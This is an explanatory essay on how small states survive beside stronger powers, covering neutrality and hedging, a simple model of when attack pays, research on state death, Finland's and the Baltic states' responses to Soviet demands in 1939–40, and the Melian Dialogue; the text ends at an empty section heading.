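# How small states survive beside stronger powers: neutrality, Finlandization and hedging

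## What small states face and the choices open to them

Small states beside much stronger ones have always had to find ways to stay independent without the means to win a war alone. Scholars of international relations made this problem a separate field of study in the late 1950s and 1960s. The policies they describe range from armed alliance against the stronger neighbour to deference towards it, with neutrality, outside guarantees and ties to several rival powers in between.

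### What makes a state small

Population is the most common measure of a small state. According to *Studying small states* (Thorhallsson, 2018), most work in political science and economics sets the ceiling at 10 or 15 million people, though some authors put it as low as one million. This measure is easy to apply, but it ignores how strong a state is relative to its neighbours. Denmark, for example, is weaker than Germany but stronger than Iceland. Ukraine had about 40 million people before the 2022 invasion, far above any of these ceilings, but it still faced a small state's problem in dealing with Russia.

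*Security Strategies of Small States in a Changing World* (Vaicekauskaitė, 2017) treats smallness as partly relational, citing a definition of the small state as the weaker side of an unequal relationship that it cannot change on its own. For questions of survival, it is enough to define a small state more narrowly, as one that cannot defeat its strong neighbour alone.

A small state cannot count on a higher authority to defend it. Realists, who explain international relations mainly through power, call this condition anarchy, meaning that there is no government above states. The UN Charter forbids conquest, but any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto action against itself. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal points out in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) that Russia could use its veto to block a referral of its own aggression to the International Criminal Court.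 When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove it out. No coalition sent armies to drive Russia out of Ukraine in 2022, when enforcing the same rule would have meant fighting a state that, unlike Iraq, had nuclear weapons.

Liberal theorists reply that institutions, trade and democracy restrain strong states even without a world government. Thorhallsson gives the example of small European states that joined the European Union partly to hold Germany in check. This argument is more convincing for states that already accept common rules than for a state whose neighbour has decided to break them.

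### The choices and their names

The terms below overlap in everyday use, and some of the distinctions carry legal weight.

| Choice | What the small state does | How it differs from the next |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Stays out of a war between others and accepts the legal duties that go with it | Applies to one war; permanent neutrality applies to all future wars |
| Permanent neutrality | Commits itself in peacetime to be neutral in every future war | A state can declare it alone; neutralization needs the great powers |
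| Neutralization | Accepts permanent neutrality settled by agreement among great powers, with or without their promise to defend it | Rests on an agreement; non-alignment is a policy that a government can drop |
| Non-alignment | Declines to join a military bloc, without taking on a neutral's legal duties | Takes no side; balancing takes a side against the threat |
| Balancing | Arms itself or finds allies against the threatening power | Opposes the threatening power; bandwagoning joins it |
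| Bandwagoning | Aligns with the threatening power | Responds to a threat from the new partner; shelter makes up for weaknesses at home |
| Seeking shelter | Relies on a larger state or an international organization for protection, markets and expertise | Accepts dependence on a protector; hedging avoids a firm choice of one |
| Hedging | Keeps useful ties with rival powers at once, as insurance against either | Spreads ties among rivals; accommodation yields to one power |
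| Accommodation | Gives a stronger power part of what it wants in order to keep self-rule in the rest | Becomes Finlandization when it spreads into domestic politics and speech |

The term Finlandization comes from Cold War Finland and was first used as a reproach. Two more terms apply to more than one entry in the table. A guarantor is a power that has promised to uphold another state's neutrality or independence. Total defence means preparing the whole society, not only the army, to withstand attack and pressure, and a neutral state can practise it as readily as an ally.

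One policy can fit two rows. A small member of NATO, for example, balances against Russia and also takes shelter with the United States. Geography does not settle the choice either. Vaicekauskaitė notes that during the Cold War Denmark and Norway balanced against the Soviet Union while Finland stayed neutral. Her review of the alliance literature suggests that bandwagoning is most likely where a state is very weak, the threat is direct and no ally is available. She also describes a trade-off between autonomy and influence that applies to all the options. Joining an alliance gives a state a voice in the alliance's decisions but may require it to take part in actions it would have avoided, while staying out preserves its freedom but gives it less say in what the great powers decide around it.

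### When an attack pays

A simple calculation helps to compare these policies. Let p be the strong power's chance of success, V the value of conquest to it, C the cost of conquest, and B what it gains by leaving the small state alone. Attack pays when

pV − C > B.

The left side is the attacker's expected gain from war: the value of the prize (V) multiplied by the chance of winning it (p), minus the losses (C) the attacker suffers whether or not it wins. The right side is the value of peace to the attacker (B). For illustration, suppose p = 0.9, V = 100 and C = 60. The expected gain from war is then 90 − 60 = 30, so a power that already gains B = 35 from peace with its neighbour does better not to attack.

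In this example the small state is safe even though it would lose the war nine times out of ten. But its margin of safety is only 5. If the strong power's generals come to believe that the war would cost 50, the expected gain from attacking rises to 40 and attacking becomes the better choice. The same happens if a trade quarrel cuts B to 25, even if nothing changes militarily.

Balancing works mainly by lowering the attacker's chance of success (p) and raising its losses (C). More troops, better weapons or an ally who will fight do both. Total defence also raises C, because a population that keeps resisting after the army has lost adds to the attacker's losses during occupation. A guarantor lowers p and raises C if the attacker believes its promise.

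V is harder for a small state to change, because it cannot move its ports, ores and farmland. But part of V often comes from keeping the territory out of a rival's hands, and all forms of neutrality aim to reduce that part. If both rivals trust a neutral state to refuse its territory to either of them, neither has to seize it first. Non-alignment offers some of the same reassurance by keeping foreign bases out, though with less legal backing.

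Accommodation and bandwagoning raise B because the strong power gets trade, deference or a calm border without fighting a war. A hedging state tries to raise B for two powers at once, while keeping a partner in reserve who could raise C if one of them turned hostile. Shelter can change any of the military terms, depending on the protector, and also gives the small state other markets to fall back on when a neighbour uses trade to coerce it.

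A policy that improves one term can worsen another. An ally's base on the small state's soil raises C, but the neighbour may see the base as a threat and put a higher value on removing it. A concession may raise B now but also raise p later by weakening the small state's defences. This is the commitment problem: a strong power cannot bind itself not to ask for more.

All four quantities are also individual leaders' estimates, which can be badly wrong. Fazal argues that invaders find it hard to predict how strongly a nation will resist, and that Vladimir Putin's expectations about Ukraine were very inaccurate. A small state may gain nothing from a high C if the neighbour's leaders do not know it is high.

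Fear, honour and domestic politics fit the formula poorly. A ruler may want a territory because he believes that history has wronged his country. One can add that desire to V, but V can then be inferred only from the ruler's behaviour, and the formula will explain any war after it happens. Governments of small states depart from the calculation too. Thorhallsson reports research on the "cod wars", a series of militarized fishing disputes between Iceland and the United Kingdom, which found that Icelandic leaders started them under heavy domestic pressure and at great risk to their country. Some realists had expected the opposite, reasoning that foreign policy mistakes are too dangerous for a small state. The calculation is best used to ask what a policy is meant to change, and it is a poor tool for predicting when an invasion will happen.

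### How often states have disappeared

*State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004) is the best-known attempt to count the states that did not survive. It defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. It uses event history analysis, a statistical method, to estimate the risk of death in each year for states that had survived until then.

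Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of anonymous study notes, gives the article's counting rules and totals. The data cover states with at least 500,000 people and either diplomatic recognition or membership of the League of Nations or the UN. Conquest, prolonged occupation, dissolution and merger into a federation all counted as deaths. A state that later returned counted as a new case. By these rules, 50 of 202 states died between 1816 and 2003, 35 of them violently.

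Her later article reports that about a quarter of all states suffered a violent death between 1816 and 1945, and that a state vanished every three years on average. The two counts are compatible because many of the 202 states came into being after 1945, when violent death had become rare, and they lower the overall share.

The clearest pattern is the greater danger to buffer states, which lie between two rivals. According to the notes, their yearly risk of violent death was about 2.4 times that of other states. In Fazal's explanation, each rival would accept an independent buffer but fears that the other will take it and gain strength and position. Neither can make a believable promise to leave it alone, so either may seize it even without wanting the land for its own sake. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves for this reason between 1772 and 1795, before Fazal's data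 begin.

Fear of a rival can change the result in the earlier example. Suppose the strong power still gains 35 from a quiet neighbour, but now sees a one-in-five chance that its rival will seize the country, in which case it would lose 40. Leaving the small state alone is then worth 0.8 × 35 − 0.2 × 40 = 20. The expected gain from attack is still 30, so the strong power now does better by attacking, even though the small state has done nothing and is no weaker than before. The rival can make the same calculation, and each side's preparations then confirm the other's fear.

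Fazal found only a weak link between a state's power and its survival, and alliances reportedly made no clear difference either. These findings challenge the advice that small states should arm and seek allies, but they don't show that arms and allies are useless. States in danger are the most likely to seek allies, so allied states may appear no safer in the data even if their alliances protect them. National power is also only a rough measure of p, which depends on the particular opponent and frontier.

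Butcher (2025) argues in *Before Colonization* that lists of states for the nineteenth century are heavily biased towards Europe and the Americas and leave out much of Africa, Asia and the Middle East. According to the Asian Review of Books, he and Ryan Griffiths count about 219 states in 1820 alone, more than Fazal's data contain for nearly two centuries. Many of the missing states fell to colonial conquest, so her totals probably understate how often states died.

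The finding about buffers has nevertheless held up in a larger set of states. Lemke's *How States Die* studies many more states at risk, including, according to the political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, who reviewed the book, groups that control territory without recognition, such as Somaliland. Its chapter *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) finds strong support for the claim that buffers are at greater risk, and no support for the rival explanation that territorial disputes both make states buffers and cause their deaths. Buffers also lose more of their wars. Lemke, like Fazal, finds no relation between a state's strength and its survival. Gleditsch has reservations about how broad the definition is, since it covers some cases where a territorial group merely replaces a government.

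The other large change came after the Second World War, when a state's yearly risk of violent death fell to about 6 per cent of its earlier level, by one estimate. Fazal credits much of this fall to a norm against conquest that the United States backed, though nuclear weapons, stable Cold War blocs and growing trade also reduced the risk, and their effects are hard to separate from the norm's. She does not expect the norm to last under all conditions, and *Conquests Are Back* (Fazal 2025) describes it as already weakening. The norm also protects whole states better than it protects parts of their territory. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), an announcement of Altman's book on the subject, reports that large conquests have declined since 1945 but small, targeted seizures have continued.

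### State, territory and self-rule

A count of state deaths leaves out much of what a small state can lose, because the state itself, its territory and its self-rule can each survive without the others.

When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Ukraine lost territory but remained a state and continued to govern the rest. Hungary kept its borders and its UN seat after the Soviet invasion of 1956, but the Soviet Union had installed a government it favored. The American occupation of Iraq after 2003 also left the country's borders unchanged, but it can count as a violent state death under Fazal's definition because the occupier took control of foreign policy. Self-rule can also exist without a state. Finland had its own laws and administration as a grand duchy of the Russian Empire from 1809, more than a century before independence.

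A state that dies may later return, as Poland did after more than a century. About half of the states that died violently after 1816 later returned, and Fazal identifies nationalist resistance as an important predictor of which ones did.

These differences matter when a strong neighbour makes a demand. A government may cede a province to save the state, or defer to the neighbour on foreign policy to keep its own courts and elections. Both would count as survival in Fazal's data, as long as the government had not formally surrendered control of its foreign policy.

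## Deciding whether to concede or refuse: Finland and the Baltic states, 1939–40

In the autumn of 1939 the Soviet Union made demands of four small neighbours within three weeks. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania conceded, and lost their independence the following summer. Finland refused, fought for three and a half months and lost far more land than Stalin had first asked for, but remained independent. The comparison only partly supports the common conclusion that a small state should fight, because the four states differed in much more than their decisions.

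The Molotov–Ribbentrop Pact of 23 August 1939, a non-aggression treaty between Germany and the Soviet Union, left Finland and the Baltic states exposed. Its secret protocol put Finland, Estonia and Latvia in the Soviet sphere of interest, and a second agreement on 28 September added most of Lithuania.

### What the Soviet government asked for

Estonia's foreign minister, Karl Selter, arrived in Moscow on 24 September expecting to sign a trade treaty. According to the *Minutes of the Soviet-Estonian Negotiations for the Mutual Assistance Pact of 1939* (1968), which Selter signed, the Soviet premier and foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, complained instead that an interned Polish submarine had escaped from Tallinn. He demanded a mutual assistance pact and military bases, and asked Selter not to compel the Soviet Union to use force. Selter flew home to consult and returned three days later,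 ready to negotiate. Molotov then announced that an unidentified submarine had sunk a Soviet steamer, and increased his demands. He now wanted to station 35,000 troops around Estonia and have them protect its internal order as well. Stalin joined the talks, dropped the policing role and reduced the number of troops to 25,000.

Estonia and the Soviet Union signed on 28 September. Under the *Pact of Mutual Assistance Between the U.S.S.R. and Estonia* (1968), the bases remained Estonian territory and the agreement was not to impair Estonia's sovereignty. A confidential protocol allowed the 25,000 Soviet troops to stay only while the war in Europe lasted. Latvia and Lithuania signed similar pacts within two weeks. A timeline by Communist Crimes, a history website, gives the troop ceilings for all three countries.

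| State | Date | Soviet troops | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Signed 28 September | 25,000 | Naval bases on two islands and at Paldiski, and airfields |
| Latvia | Signed 5 October | 30,000 | Naval bases and airfields |
| Lithuania | Signed 10 October | 20,000 | Army bases; Lithuania received Vilnius |
| Finland | Demanded 14 October, refused | 5,000 | Thirty-year lease at Hanko; 2,761 sq km to cede, 5,529 sq km offered in return |

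Stalin and Molotov first proposed a mutual assistance pact to Finland, then withdrew the idea when the Finns objected. The Soviet government's *Меморандум правительства СССР правительству Финляндии* (1939), a memorandum of 14 October, set out their other terms: a lease on the port of Hanko, at the mouth of the Gulf of Finland, and the acquisition of several islands, part of the Karelian Isthmus and part of a peninsula on the Arctic coast. They said these terms were for the safety of Leningrad, which lay 32 kilometres from the border, within range of heavy guns.

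Finland bargained with the Soviet Union. *The Development of Finnish-Soviet Relations During the Autumn of 1939* (1940), a collection of documents that Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs issued to justify the Finnish position, shows that the government offered most of the islands and a small border change near Leningrad on 23 October, and more of the isthmus in November. The Soviet side cut the proposed Hanko garrison to 4,000, promised to remove it when the war in the west ended, and stopped asking Finland to dismantle its border fortifications. It also offered to buy Hanko or to take some nearby islands instead. The Finnish foreign minister, Eljas Erkko, told reporters that his government had accepted about two-thirds of the proposals, according to a press report archived in Papers Past. The talks broke down on 13 November over Hanko and the border on the isthmus.

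### How the governments judged their chances

On paper, the three Baltic states together were no weaker than Finland. ICDS's *The Loss of the Baltics' Independence* (2018), an essay from an Estonian research centre, estimates that they could have mobilized some 570,000 men and had weapons for perhaps 340,000. Finland had 295,000 men when its war began. The Baltic states also had more than 400 aircraft to Finland's 114, and about twice as many guns.

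But these forces belonged to three separate armies. Estonia and Latvia had been allies since 1923, yet by the late 1930s Latvia's generals feared Germany most and Estonia's feared the Soviet Union. Lithuania had spent years in disputes with Poland over Vilnius and with Germany over Klaipėda. The three countries' foreign ministers met regularly from 1934 but rarely agreed. In 1939 each government negotiated alone, and once Estonia had agreed to admit Soviet troops, Latvia faced the prospect of fighting the Red Army on two sides.

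Geography also favoured Finland. Its border with the Soviet Union was about twice as long as that of the Baltic states, but forest, lakes and a shortage of roads confined an invader to a few routes. Latvia's 296-kilometre Soviet border had no natural obstacles. Finland could bring in arms through Sweden, whereas the Soviet fleet could cut off Estonia by sea.

The Soviet threat to Estonia was real. Tannberg and Tarvel (2006), in *Documents on the Soviet Military Occupation of Estonia in 1940*, used Russian archives to show that the Red Army had massed 437,235 men and 3,052 tanks against Estonia and Latvia by early October. Estonia's peacetime army numbered 22,500, and Selter told Stalin that it had not mobilized. The Soviet Baltic Fleet had orders to destroy the Estonian navy if the negotiations failed.

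No other country offered to help. Molotov told Selter that Britain could do nothing in the Baltic and that Germany was busy in the west. As the Estonians left Molotov's office on 27 September, they found the German foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, in the waiting room. Selter's delegation concluded that refusal would expose Estonians to war, conquest and "partial destruction", and that a people destroyed or long subdued would have no future. Molotov warned Lithuania's leaders on 3 October that he would disregard their country's neutrality if they refused. They reasoned much as the Estonians had, and a publication of the Seimas, the Lithuanian parliament, describes their aim as preserving the life of the nation. In Latvia, the war minister told President Kārlis Ulmanis that the army was short of weapons and ammunition.

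Finland's diplomatic prospects were hardly better. On 9 October, Berlin telegraphed its minister in Helsinki that it could hardly intervene, according to a summary in *Finland in the Soviet foreign policy 1939—1940*, a guide to diplomatic documents. But the Finns had seen what Estonia signed, and the government used the eight weeks between the Soviet invitation to talks and the attack to call up reservists and evacuate cities. It refused the base partly because the garrison "could also be used for an attack upon Finland", and rejected the new border because it lay too close to Viipuri, the main export harbour. Erkko also pointed out that the Soviet Union was already bound by treaty to respect the existing border, and asked what guarantee there was that it would keep new promises if it did not keep those.

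### When a concession makes the next attack cheaper

Erkko's question describes the commitment problem. How much it matters depends on what the small state gives away.

In the earlier example, the strong power held back because war was worth 30 to it and peace 35. Now suppose that the small state admits foreign garrisons. The strong power values them in peacetime, so B rises to 50. But its troops also hold ports and airfields behind the defenders' lines. If p rises from 0.9 to 0.98 and C falls from 60 to 20, war is now worth

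0.98 × 100 − 20 = 78.

The small state has made peace more valuable to its neighbour but is in much greater danger. Arguably, V should fall once the neighbour has the bases, since they were part of the prize. Even with V at 80, war would be worth 58.4, still more than 50.

By contrast, a trade treaty that raises B from 35 to 45 without changing pV − C increases the margin of safety from 5 to 15. In general, a concession makes a state safer only if it raises B by more than it raises pV − C. The bases in the example made the state less safe because they raised B by 15 and pV − C by 48.

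In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon used the Winter War to illustrate this problem. He argued that two states may both prefer a limited transfer of territory to a war, but if the territory is strategic, the weaker side may choose to fight while it still can. The transfer would change the balance of power and give the stronger side an incentive to demand more, even if neither side was mistaken about the other's intentions. Fearon wrote that Finland refused to cede islands in the gulf, but the Finnish documents show that it offered most of them. This correction helps his argument, because Finland gave way on the islands but held out over the base and the stretch of border that mattered most to its own defence.

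He added that the problem should lead to war only under restrictive conditions. If the two sides could trade land in small enough pieces, they could keep adjusting the bargain as their strength changed. War becomes possible when even the smallest practical transfer causes a large jump in one side's chances of victory. The talks over Estonia's garrisons show why such jumps occur. Selter proposed 5,000 men, then 10,000. Stalin replied that the force must not be too small: "You surround them and destroy them." The Estonians could have destroyed a garrison weak enough to reassure them, while one strong enough to satisfy Stalin could help occupy the country.

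Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism in the Munich crisis of 1938. Czechoslovakia gave up its fortified borderlands to Germany, and less than six months later German troops occupied Prague without a battle. Stalin and Molotov assured Selter that they did not want to act as Germany had in Czechoslovakia.

Even with bases in the Baltic states, Soviet commanders evidently expected some resistance to the takeover in June 1940. By that summer the Soviet Union already had 66,946 men, 1,065 tanks and 526 aircraft inside the three countries. Tannberg and Tarvel found that the Red Army still gathered about 435,000 men for the takeover and prepared camps for tens of thousands of prisoners. But because of the bases, Soviet troops no longer had to fight their way to the ports and airfields. ICDS, though highly critical of the Baltic governments, judges that large-scale resistance would by then have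 been hopeless.

A foreign base doesn't always lead to occupation, either. Finland had to lease Hanko to the Soviet Union after all in March 1940, but the Soviets never used the base to occupy the country. By then Finland had an experienced army still in the field, and the Soviet garrison was on a single peninsula rather than spread across the country.

### What each choice cost

On 26 November 1939 the Soviet government falsely accused Finland of shelling the border village of Mainila, and four days later it attacked. About 26,000 Finns died in the war that followed, and Soviet figures published much later list about 127,000 dead and missing on the Soviet side. Under the peace treaty of 12 March 1940, Finland gave up some 35,000 square kilometres, about nine per cent of its territory. That was nearly thirteen times the area demanded in the October memorandum, and this time Finland received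 no land in return. More than 400,000 people left the ceded areas for the rest of Finland. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Soviet Territorial Annexations* puts the number at nearly half a million.

The pacts gained the Baltic states about eight months. When Germany invaded France in May 1940, Stalin could no longer count on a long war in the west to protect him, and he moved against the Baltic states. Molotov gave Lithuania an ultimatum shortly before midnight on 14 June, and gave Latvia and Estonia theirs on the afternoon of 16 June, with answers due that night. He accused all three of breaking the pacts and demanded that they form new governments and admit more troops. The order for the 8th Army to attack Estonia and Latvia dated from 13 June, the day before the first ultimatum.

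All three governments gave in. About seven weeks later, as Eurozine's *Baltic battleground* recounts, the Supreme Soviet in Moscow accepted the three countries as Soviet republics. Ulmanis and the Estonian president, Konstantin Päts, died in Soviet custody. The Soviet police deported more than 40,000 people from the three countries in June 1941 and over 90,000 more in March 1949. Between 1941 and 1944 the Germans and local collaborators murdered most of the Jews of Lithuania and Latvia, more than 250,000 people. Estonia's population fell from about 1.1 million before the war to roughly 850,000 in 1945. War deaths, executions, deportations and flight account for much of the fall, as do the resettlement of Baltic Germans and the transfer of border districts to Russia.

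Germany and the Soviet Union would probably have fought across the Baltic states whatever those states had signed in 1939, so not all these losses can be blamed on the decision to sign. The three states regained independence in 1991, but after half a century of foreign rule.

### Whether resistance saved Finland

Finland benefited first from a Soviet misjudgement. Late in November the commander of the Soviet 9th Army planned to cut Finland in two within 20 days. On 1 December the Soviet government recognized a new Finnish government under the exiled communist Otto Kuusinen, and for a time refused to deal with any other. It evidently expected little opposition. Finland's resistance did not deter Stalin from attacking, because he did not foresee it. It influenced him only after the attack, when it showed him that C was much higher than he had assumed. In January he dropped Kuusinen and began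 to negotiate with the real government in Helsinki.

By March the Red Army had broken through on the isthmus, and the Finnish army was close to exhaustion. It is less certain why Stalin stopped there. Britain and France were planning to send troops through Norway and Sweden. The force would have been small and late, one of its aims was to seize Sweden's iron ore, and Norway and Sweden refused to let it pass. Still, the plan gave Stalin good reason to settle quickly and avoid a war with Britain and France, and it existed only because Finland had held out through the winter.

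Germany did not help Finland during the Winter War, but did so afterwards for its own purposes. In November 1940 Molotov went to Berlin and asked Hitler to let the Soviet Union deal with Finland as it had dealt with its other neighbours. Hitler refused because he wanted Finnish nickel and timber and was already considering an invasion of the Soviet Union. If he had agreed, Finland might have kept its independence for only a year after the Winter War.

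With German support, Finland joined the invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941, recovered its lost land and lost it again in 1944. More than 60,000 Finns died in this second war. The hope of recovering Karelia was a main reason for joining, so some of those deaths should be counted among the consequences of Finland's refusal in 1939. Finland again escaped occupation in 1944 because its army halted the Soviet summer offensive and Stalin wanted his divisions for the advance on Germany. Finnish leaders drew on this record of hard-fought resistance in later dealings with Moscow.

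Resistance was therefore probably necessary for Finland's survival, but it was not enough. It would have been less likely to succeed in Estonia, which had less than a third of Finland's population, no friendly neutral on its land border and a hostile fleet offshore. Given what it knew, the Estonian delegation in Moscow had reasonable grounds for putting the lives of Estonians first.

The Baltic governments' conduct around that decision is harder to defend. ICDS points out that they never formed a common front or appealed to the League of Nations, to which all three belonged. They told the world that the pacts were voluntary. Hoping that Germany would eventually drive the Soviet troops out, they set up no governments in exile, though some of their own diplomats urged them to. Acting differently would not have required them to win a war. Finland's appeal to the League got the Soviet Union expelled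 in December 1939, which brought Finland sympathy and some material help, though no foreign army.

### Whether Finland could have conceded safely

J. K. Paasikivi, who led the delegation to Moscow, and Marshal Gustaf Mannerheim, who chaired the defence council, were among the best-informed Finns. Both thought the army unready for war and wanted to offer the Soviet Union more. Mannerheim suggested offering another island in place of Hanko. On 2 December Molotov told the American ambassador that he would have reached agreement if Paasikivi had come alone. Molotov had good reason by then to blame the war on other Finns, but the Soviet side had reduced its terms several times.

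Older evidence also suggests that Soviet planners regarded Finland differently from the Baltic states. A secret Red Army staff report of 1928, quoted by Tannberg and Tarvel, accepted Finland's right to independence but called the existence of the Baltic "dwarf states" economically unjustified. Some Finnish historians took up the case for concession in the 1970s, when friendship with the Soviet Union was official policy.

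Stalin's private remarks weaken this case. On 25 October 1939 he told Georgi Dimitrov, head of the Communist International, that the Baltic pacts were a way to draw countries into the Soviet orbit. He said the Soviet Union would respect their domestic systems for now, and in time they would sovietize themselves. He said this during the talks with Finland, to which he had first offered the same kind of pact. Quillette's *Stopped Cold* (2021) argues that he wanted naval bases and also wanted to recover the old Tsarist border in the north-west.

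The Kuusinen government is more ambiguous evidence of Stalin's aims. According to Kirby, its treaty with Moscow gave Finland 70,000 square kilometres of Soviet Karelia in return for only 3,970 on the isthmus. Stalin was apparently willing to give up a great deal of land if he controlled the government that received it. But he made the treaty after Finland had refused his demands, so it may show what he wanted once war had begun rather than what he would have demanded after a peaceful settlement.

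The argument over Stalin's original aims cannot settle whether Finland should have conceded. He might have wanted only a safe Leningrad in October 1939 and still have wanted all of Finland in June 1940, when the fall of France had removed the main check on him. Had Finland conceded, it would have been much less able to refuse him then, with a Soviet garrison at Hanko and weaker defences on the isthmus. Mannerheim's suggestion of offering an island was the better gamble, because it would have given Stalin part of what he asked for without placing Soviet troops on the mainland. We do not know whether Stalin would have accepted it.

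### Questions to ask of a demand

An adviser to a small state that receives such a demand should ask:

- What could the neighbour do the day after the concession that it cannot do now? Troops, ports and fortified ground need a much harder look than trade or symbols.
- Could the small state reverse the concession if the neighbour broke its word, and who would decide when a "temporary" measure had ended?
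- Did the terms change during the talks? A new pretext that appears just as one side agrees suggests that more demands will follow.
- What has happened to other states that accepted the same terms, and can those still deciding give a common answer?
- What might soon lower the neighbour's gain from peace, such as the defeat of a rival that now occupies its attention?
- If the government refuses, how long can the army hold, by what route will supplies arrive, and who would benefit from a longer war?
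- Does the neighbour know what an attack would cost it? If not, how can the government show it before the deadline?
- Who could lawfully speak for the state from abroad if the capital fell?

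## Arguing with a stronger power: the Melian Dialogue

A small state can also try to argue a stronger power out of its demands. Erkko did so in 1939 when he reminded the Soviet government of the treaty it had already signed. The best-known attempt was in 416 BC, when the leaders of Melos, a Greek island, tried to persuade an Athenian army to leave them in peace. They failed, and after a siege the Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children.

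The debate survives in the Melian Dialogue, a passage in Book 5 (chapters 84–116) of Thucydides' history of the war between Athens and Sparta. Thucydides, an Athenian, was in exile at the time and did not hear the debate, so much of the wording must be his own.

### Melos and the Athenian demand

Athens ruled nearly all the Aegean islands through the Delian League, an alliance that had become an empire of tribute-paying cities. Melos was the only significant island outside the league. The Melians were descended from Spartan colonists, but Thucydides writes in chapter 84 that they stayed neutral until the Athenians ravaged their land and drove them into open hostility.

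An inscription found near Sparta complicates this account. It records that the Melians gave the Spartans 20 minas of silver, about 12.5 kilograms, for the war. Its date is uncertain. If the Melians gave the silver in 428 or 427, they were helping one side before Athens had attacked them. If they gave it a year or two later, they may have been responding to a raid in 426, when the Athenian general Nicias landed with 2,000 heavy infantry and plundered the island.

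The other inscription, translated in Attic Inscriptions Online's *Decrees about reassessment of tribute of the Delian League*, is an Athenian tribute list of 425/4. It lists Melos at 15 talents, roughly 390 kilograms of silver, and the editors mention no earlier payment by the island. Athens was claiming tribute from a state it didn't yet control, and Melos refused to pay. Thucydides names no specific offence by the Melians, and they had probably done little to provoke the attack.

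In the summer of 416 BC, Athens and Sparta were formally at peace, and Athens had troops to spare. It sent 38 ships and more than 3,000 soldiers to Melos, whose whole population may have been only about 3,000. Athens's allies supplied about 1,500 of the soldiers. Benjamin Jowett's translation of Thucydides gives the number of Athenian heavy infantry as 1,200, while Richard Crawley's, in *Sixteenth Year of the War*, gives 1,600.

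Before doing any damage, the Athenian generals sent envoys to negotiate. The Melian leaders did not let the envoys address the people and heard them in a small meeting of officials and leading men. The envoys offered to let Melos keep its land if it became an ally of Athens and paid tribute (chapter 111).

The Melians refused. The Athenians built a wall around the town and left part of their force to blockade it. The defenders twice captured sections of the wall and once brought in grain, but they could not break the siege. In the winter Athens sent reinforcements, some citizens betrayed the town, and it surrendered unconditionally. The Athenians then killed all the men of military age, enslaved the women and children, and settled 500 colonists on the island (chapter 116).

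### The arguments on each side

In chapter 89, the Athenian envoys began by ruling out appeals to justice. They would not claim that they deserved their empire for defeating Persia or that Melos had wronged them. In return, the Melians should not plead that they had done Athens no harm. In the envoys' view, justice came into human affairs only when both sides were under equal pressure. Otherwise, "the powerful exact what they can, and the weak grant what they must".

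Many readers take this to mean that justice exists only between states of equal strength. Bosworth (2009), in *The Humanitarian Aspect of the Melian Dialogue*, an essay first published in 1993, argues that the two sides must instead be under equal pressure to reach a settlement. In 425 Athens had trapped a Spartan force on the island of Sphacteria. Sparta badly needed peace and Athens did not, so Athens demanded territory and the talks failed. By 421 both sides needed peace, and they agreed on terms that both could call fair. On this reading, a weak state can get a much stronger one to consider its rights if the stronger one also needs an agreement, but in 416 Athens needed nothing from Melos except surrender.

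The Melians accepted the rule against appeals to justice, but argued that justice served Athens' own interest. In chapter 90 they said that anyone in danger should be able to appeal to what is fair, which Crawley's translation of Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War* calls "our common protection". Athens would need this protection more than most, because a fallen empire could expect terrible revenge. The Athenian envoys replied that Sparta, itself a ruling power, was not cruel to those it defeated. They said that Athens feared its own subjects more, and would take that risk.

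Events partly supported both sides. The historian Xenophon wrote that when Athens lost its fleet in 405, its citizens feared suffering what they had inflicted on Melos. Sparta took away their empire and pulled down their walls, but it spared the city.

In chapter 94 the Melians asked whether Athens would accept them as neutral friends. This too was an appeal to Athenian interest, since a friendly neutral would do Athens no harm. The envoys answered that Melian friendship would hurt them more than Melian hostility, because their subjects would see it as proof of weakness. The Melians objected that these subjects could surely tell an independent state from a colony or a defeated rebel. The envoys said their subjects saw no difference, and believed that any state still free was free because Athens was afraid to attack it. They added that Athens, which claimed to rule the sea, could not make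 an exception for an island.

In the earlier calculation, Athens thought that B, its gain from leaving the small state alone, was negative. Suppose p = 0.9, V = 20 and C = 20. The expected gain from attack is 18 − 20 = −2, so the island is not worth conquering for its own sake. But if leaving it free would encourage revolts and so lose Athens 10, then B = −10 and attack is still the better choice. Neutrality usually protects a small state by giving its neighbour a quiet border, but it does not protect the state when the neighbour objects to the example that the state's independence sets.

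The Melians then warned, in chapter 98, that an attack would turn every other neutral state against Athens. This was probably their best appeal to Athenian self-interest. The Athenian envoys thought that the mainland states felt too secure to take precautions quickly, and that discontented islanders were the real danger. No coalition of neutrals rescued Melos. Revolts did spread through the empire a few years later, but they followed a disastrous Athenian defeat in Sicily, and it is hard to say whether the example of Melos made them more or less likely.

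From chapter 100 the Melians mostly stopped appealing to Athens' interests. They appealed to honour, saying it would be cowardly to give up their freedom without a fight. The envoys replied that honour was at stake in a contest between equals, while Melos had to decide whether it would survive. The Melians said that the fortune of war did not always favour the larger side. The envoys answered that hope was safe only for people who had something else to fall back on. When the Melians said they trusted the gods to favour the righteous, the envoys replied that gods and men alike rule wherever they can, by a law of nature that Athens had not made.

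The Melians' remaining argument was that Sparta would help them, which would have mattered more than anything else they said if it had been true. They expected help partly because they were kin and Sparta would be ashamed to abandon them. Helping was also in Sparta's interest, they argued, because its other friends would distrust it if it let a colony fall. They said ships could slip past the Athenian navy, or the Spartans could invade Athenian territory instead. The Athenian envoys answered that the Spartans cared for honour mainly when it suited them, rarely attacked without superior strength, and would not cross a sea that Athens controlled. They added that Athens had never abandoned a siege because of an enemy elsewhere.

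The Melians had good reason to doubt that Sparta would help them. In 423 the Spartan commander Brasidas encouraged the town of Scione to revolt against Athens, then took most of his troops on another campaign. In the peace of 421 Sparta left Scione to the Athenians, who killed its men and enslaved its women and children. During the siege of Melos, Sparta did not end the peace even when an Athenian garrison plundered Spartan territory.

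### What an argument from interest needed

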